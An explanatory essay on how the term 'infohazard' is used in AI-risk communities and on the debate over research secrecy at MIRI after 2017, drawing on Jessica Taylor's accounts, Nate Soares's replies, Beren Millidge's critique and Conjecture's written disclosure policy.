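On 15 July 2022, Yudkowsky returned to the question in a LessWrong post. He imagined a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing it might benefit the average person, who could conquer somewhere or sell the method, but society would rather nobody knew it than everybody did. He gave the DNA sequence of smallpox as a more realistic example. He now wanted to reserve "infohazard" for information that would make a person say, "Don't tell me that", such as the ending of a half-read book. He worried that the mystical connotations the word had picked up from this use would be attached to information that was dangerous in a much more mundane way.

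He considered calling the mundane kind "malinfo" or "sociohazard", then preferred a commenter's "outfohazard", and ended up with "exfohazard". In 2021 he had counted the antimatter spell as a group infohazard and wanted the technical term to cover it. Under the new scheme, the spell is an exfohazard, because it helps each wizard who learns it but harms them all if many do. The change brought him closer to Taylor than either of them remarked on, because an exfohazard by definition sets what is good for each person against what is good for everyone.

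Several commenters defended the older usage. One argued that Bostrom's paper had already defined the word, so changing its meaning would only confuse people, and that most people used it for things like smallpox. Another thought the collective danger was the more important idea and should keep the familiar name, while knowledge that harms the knower should be called a "cognitohazard". Others pointed out that Bostrom's own definition is much broader than smallpox, and that under it even a murderer could call his phone's location history an infohazard.

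One commenter drew on Taylor's post to argue that the formal definition of "infohazard" is dangerously broad. Most listeners take the word to mean something everyone should want to suppress, but the definition also covers whatever the speaker would like to suppress. A church could call a priest's past abuse of children an infohazard because the news would distress the congregation. If challenged, it could retreat to the true but much weaker claim that the news would cause distress. The commenter therefore proposed interpreting "infohazard", when used without explanation, as "information that I want suppressed", and expecting anyone with a good reason for secrecy to give it immediately.

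Someone replied that corrupt people would switch to another word, and that a speaker's use of a word is poor grounds for accusing them of corruption. The proposer agreed that the church could make its case without the word, but thought the word would help it. The demand for reasons is sensible and close to Taylor's own advice, but as a rule for guessing motives, the proposal goes further than her argument. A listener who followed it would start by distrusting the virologist and the priest equally, although only the priest's church has something of its own to hide.

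### Which meaning prevailed

Bostrom's meaning has prevailed. Almost six months after Yudkowsky's post, a commenter said they still mostly heard "infohazard" used in the original way. LessWrong's *Information Hazards* page, last edited in February 2024, still gives Bostrom's definition, and the Effective Altruism Forum's *Information hazard* page also uses his broad sense. Some writers about AI risk have adopted "exfohazard" in addition to the older word. In their 2025 script, Liu and Writer treat exfohazards as one type of infohazard, alongside the kinds that harm the knower.

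Recent research also follows Bostrom. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) cites him in saying that some research, such as certain work on biological weapons, creates information hazards too great to justify it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes information hazards as "information that may be harmful to share", and lists them among the reasons it is hard to assess how much AI helps people make biological and chemical weapons. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) calls its own finding, that AI can bring people with little training in biology up to expert level, an attention hazard. The researchers published it without operational details so that biosecurity specialists could prepare.

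Three documents are a small sample, but in all of them the researchers worry about what people might do with the information, and none tells readers they would be better off not knowing it. This fits Taylor's general claim that infohazards involve conflict, but it gives little support to her suspicion that the conflict is secretly with the listener.

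## What does the argument show about secrecy at MIRI?

### Taylor's account of 2017

The infohazard post does not name MIRI, but Taylor described working there in two other posts from late 2021. Both rely on her memory of events more than four years earlier. Soares, who had been her boss, replied at length to the second and found many of its claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted".

In the October post, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor recalls that MIRI became very secretive about research in 2017, as its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. Many of her colleagues had secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to admit to having one. Instead, they were to talk to an executive who would put people with similar projects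 in touch. Taylor was also discouraged from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive. She was told that a serious public conversation about timing would make AI come sooner. She later published similar forecasts and invites readers to judge how dangerous they are. She says nobody pressed her to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

*Occupational Infohazards*, which Taylor published on 18 December 2021, adds that MIRI kept some mathematics of extortion and precommitment secret. She compares it to throwing away the steering wheel in the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Suppose the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and each driver gets −10 if they crash. A driver who visibly throws away the wheel can no longer swerve. The other driver then gets −1 by swerving or −10 by crashing, and so swerves. If both drivers throw away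 their wheels at once, they crash.

A better theory of such threats could plausibly hurt people, and it would do so through conflict, as Taylor's thesis predicts. She complains that MIRI left the harm mostly unspecified. She also thought its warnings were one-sided, because MIRI urged her to think carefully about the harm publishing might do, but not about the good it might do or the harm concealment might do.

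### MIRI's own case

Taylor left MIRI in June 2017. In November 2018, Soares (2018) publicly announced in *2018 Update* that most new results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that they would stay inside MIRI unless it decided to release them, usually because of some specific benefit to safety. In his 2021 reply to Taylor, Soares used nearly the same phrase for a change that MIRI had made while she was there, so the policy probably grew out of the practices she describes. But in the 2018 text he does not mention a rule against asking colleagues about their work.

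Soares described MIRI's research as "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He could not tell whether success would also help people build more powerful AI. It might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of keeping track of rounding errors that makes computers more reliable but no faster. MIRI would want to spread such a discovery widely. Or it might resemble probability theory, which was central to developing programs that recognise pictures of cats, although the theory alone can't do this. Since a dangerous use might emerge only five or ten years after the original insight, Soares favoured long delays.

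Soares also thought secrecy would speed up the research. Researchers who worried about where an idea might lead were avoiding thinking about it, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Writing up half-formed ideas for outsiders took time and did the outsiders little good. Soares compared MIRI's notes to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages on electromagnetism, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

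Soares also listed the policy's drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get outside criticism and help other researchers, and donors would find it harder to tell whether its work deserved support. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial but thought the policy would still bring a net gain in speed.

The danger Soares describes is mainly that careless outside developers might use an insight to build AI that nobody knows how to control. That is a much stronger reason to keep results from the public than to keep colleagues from talking to each other. One advantage he claimed for the policy was that researchers could share an idea internally first and worry about its safety before releasing it more widely. A rule against asking colleagues what they are working on makes that internal sharing harder.

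### The accountability argument

Taylor's main criticism in *Occupational Infohazards* is that nobody could check whether MIRI's secrecy was necessary. MIRI made extraordinary claims about its importance to justify asking for money and years of work. It withheld the information that donors and employees needed to assess those claims, saying it was dangerous, and also withheld what they needed to assess the danger. Taylor writes that MIRI was in effect asking them "to submit to their personal authority".

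This differs from Taylor's argument about self-infohazards, since she grants that MIRI's technological secrets would not have harmed the staff who knew them. The extortion mathematics may be an exception, because a threat can't influence someone who doesn't understand it. But Taylor doesn't say whether MIRI's leaders had that in mind.

The accountability argument also holds even if no one at MIRI had a selfish motive. Suppose a donor puts the chance that MIRI has made an important discovery at 10 per cent. If MIRI would keep quiet whether or not it had made one, the donor learns nothing from its silence, and the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. That is true even if everyone at MIRI is honest and wants what the donor wants. They might overrate their own ideas, and secrecy would hide the mistake from the people best placed to notice it.

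Outsiders who can't examine MIRI's research depend on what its leaders tell them. In 2017 Taylor complained that a MIRI blog post about OpenAI was misleading. Soares explained in 2021 that he had written it as a polite official statement, more positive than his real opinion, and had expected readers to realise this. He conceded that he had been wrong to publish on MIRI's blog "with anything less than full candor". The post gave outsiders less reason to trust MIRI's assurances, though it doesn't show that he misled anyone about MIRI's research.

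### Replies to Taylor

One commenter thought MIRI's rules sounded normal. People with security clearances often can't discuss a project with others in their own small group, or even admit that it exists, and they ask a superior when they are unsure what is classified. If MIRI had something to protect, similar rules might be reasonable.

Taylor agreed that some secrecy between colleagues could be justified. But the rule against asking hid only who was working on a secret project, and a spy would learn more about AI by reading published papers. MIRI could have let people say that they had a secret project without saying what it was. This seemed better in every way, so she inferred that the rule served some other purpose, such as controlling people by isolating them. She acknowledged that people may not have intended this and may simply have been copying one another.

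Taylor's objection to the rule is stronger than her inference about its purpose, since Soares remembers a more innocent reason for it. He says that the researchers themselves wanted some closed projects, but got stuck on how far the secrecy should go, such as whether one team revealing its members would expose another team that wanted to stay hidden. He told them to come to him if they had trouble, so that they could get back to work. Taylor remembers hearing the rule at a meeting as an instruction from above, and objecting to it. She thinks MIRI may have changed it because of her objection. Both memories could be accurate, because a manager's attempt to end a tedious discussion can easily sound like an order.

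They also disagree about a remark on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Taylor wrote that Soares told her the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already available, withheld the details because he considered them too dangerous, and encouraged her to work out a design herself. She thought he was implying that he had one.

Soares remembers arguing with Taylor about when AGI would arrive. He thought she was too confident that it was far off, and said in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, the missing ideas had already been published, though he didn't consider this especially likely. He also used to suggest that researchers try to outline a program for a safe AI, ignoring limits on computing power, to find out where they were confused. He guesses that she mistook this exercise for a real assignment. He says he never believed she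 could produce a workable design and never meant to imply that he had one. Taylor added his corrections to her post, but still thinks her interpretation was reasonable at the time.

Nobody can now check what was said in the conversation. If Soares is right, there was no secret, but Taylor still left believing there was one. In a workplace where people routinely withhold information, it is hard to tell whether a colleague means "I know, but I can't say" or "for all we know".

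Taylor also argued that MIRI's leaders applied conflict theory to everyone but themselves. She had suggested persuading people at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to care about alignment. As she recalls, Soares and Yudkowsky called this naive, because DeepMind would not stop dangerous research even if given good reasons to. They thought MIRI could reasonably develop precursors of AGI itself and compete. A commenter objected that these were beliefs about how DeepMind would behave, and that almost nobody thinks its researchers want to destroy the world. Soares said he had meant that persuasion would take too long, and that laboratories would listen more readily to someone who had already solved the problem.

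Taylor answered that conflict theory treats a laboratory as a competitor to beat, whereas mistake theory treats it as a participant in a discussion. That describes how people behave in a conflict, but they can behave the same way without one. A passenger who grabs the wheel from a driver who is falling asleep doesn't stop to argue, although both want to arrive alive. The objection is therefore sound, but it doesn't affect the accountability argument.

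Another commenter asked how anyone could be paid to study ideas that are dangerous to spread, if they must also share them to prove they deserve the money. The commenter suggested treating Yudkowsky's public writing as grounds for something like academic tenure. Donors could support him because of that writing, and nobody would have to accept opinions or instructions based on work they couldn't see. The person who replied accepted the idea of tenure and listed three ways to show that you have a secret without giving it away: demonstrate what it can do, let a third party evaluate it in confidence, or produce public work that is just as impressive. Taylor points out that mathematicians of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries won public contests with secret methods.

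Such evidence could make a large difference to the donor who began at 10 per cent. If an independent reviewer would endorse 80 per cent of important discoveries and 10 per cent of worthless ones, an endorsement would raise the donor's estimate to about 47 per cent. But MIRI would have struggled to provide a demonstration. Soares admitted in 2018 that the case for its new research rested mostly on abstract arguments and that MIRI had little it could show working.

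### What came of the research

Two years after MIRI announced the policy, its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon (2020), reported in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that there had been "limited progress" in the directions it began in 2017. MIRI announced in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was scaling them back. In a summary on LessWrong, it quoted Soares as saying that they had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as their main effort. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it expected to prioritize policy and communications over research.

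MIRI does not appear to have published the withheld work. In 2018 Soares said he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which asks how an AI could trust a successor it designs. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and a commenter later noted that it still had not appeared. MIRI continued to publish other mathematics about agents, including Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames* in 2020. In *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, the comment thread under her December post, Taylor wrote that MIRI had produced far fewer good publications since 2017 and that she doubted its private research was as good as its earlier public work. She added that she might be exaggerating the change out of disillusionment.

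The secrecy could have been justified despite the failure. Suppose that publishing a line of research would bring 20 units of benefit, but has a 5 per cent chance of helping someone build a dangerous AI, which would do 1,000 units of harm. Publishing then has an expected value of −30, so it is better to keep the work secret, even though 95 times out of 100 no danger will materialise and the secrecy will look foolish in hindsight. If the chance of harm is only 1 per cent, the expected value is +10 and it is better to publish. Whether MIRI chose well depends on what its researchers could reasonably have believed in 2018, and outsiders have never had the evidence to judge.

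The failure of MIRI's research undermines the hope that secrecy would make MIRI fast enough to succeed, and it supports Taylor's belief that the institute's leaders had no secret plan for AGI. It doesn't show that secrecy held the research back, because most attempts at a hard problem fail, in public or in private. Other researchers can't learn from the failure without knowing what MIRI tried.

### Overclaiming and written rules

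In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, Beren Millidge describes a similar problem in AI safety more widely. Millidge recalls hearing many times about "super infohazardous" ideas that, once their inventors explained them, turned out to have been in the published literature for years, with mixed results. Someone who thinks an idea is too dangerous to pursue has little reason to check whether it is new or test whether it works. Claiming to have such an idea also makes a person look clever and responsible, and nobody can prove the claim wrong. Millidge compares this to a market in which traders cannot bet against an overpriced share.

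Millidge would accept secrecy only with strong evidence that an idea advances AI more than a typical paper at a leading conference, works on real systems at scale, is not already known in the field, and has no particular value for safety. MIRI's 2018 research would have failed this test, because its purpose was safety and the researchers didn't expect it to improve existing systems. Soares would presumably reply that by the time there is strong evidence of danger, it may be too late to withhold the idea. Millidge offers personal observations, without names or a count of cases, but they show how the accountability problem can arise among people who all mean well. Millidge treats deliberate abuse separately, warning that leaders could use secrecy to stop staff from telling each other about bad treatment.

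Conjecture, a company working on AI alignment, tried to prevent some of these problems with a written policy, published in 2022. Conjecture argued that trust does not scale. If each of 30 employees has a 95 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent. So every secret project has a document listing who knows about it and what they may tell others. Employees may say that they are working on something secret, which is the alternative Taylor wanted at MIRI. The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of AGI, and explicitly excludes anything that is merely bad for the company's reputation, so a manager who used it to hide an embarrassment would be breaking the rules.

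The policy does less to stop people from withholding too much. Before Conjecture releases information from a private project, everyone on the project must agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. Keeping something secret requires no outside approval. Any employee can ask to start a project in secret, and the coordinator, who is also the head of the company, must give a reason for refusing. Outsiders might therefore stop Conjecture from publishing something dangerous, but they would have no occasion to say that a secret was worthless.
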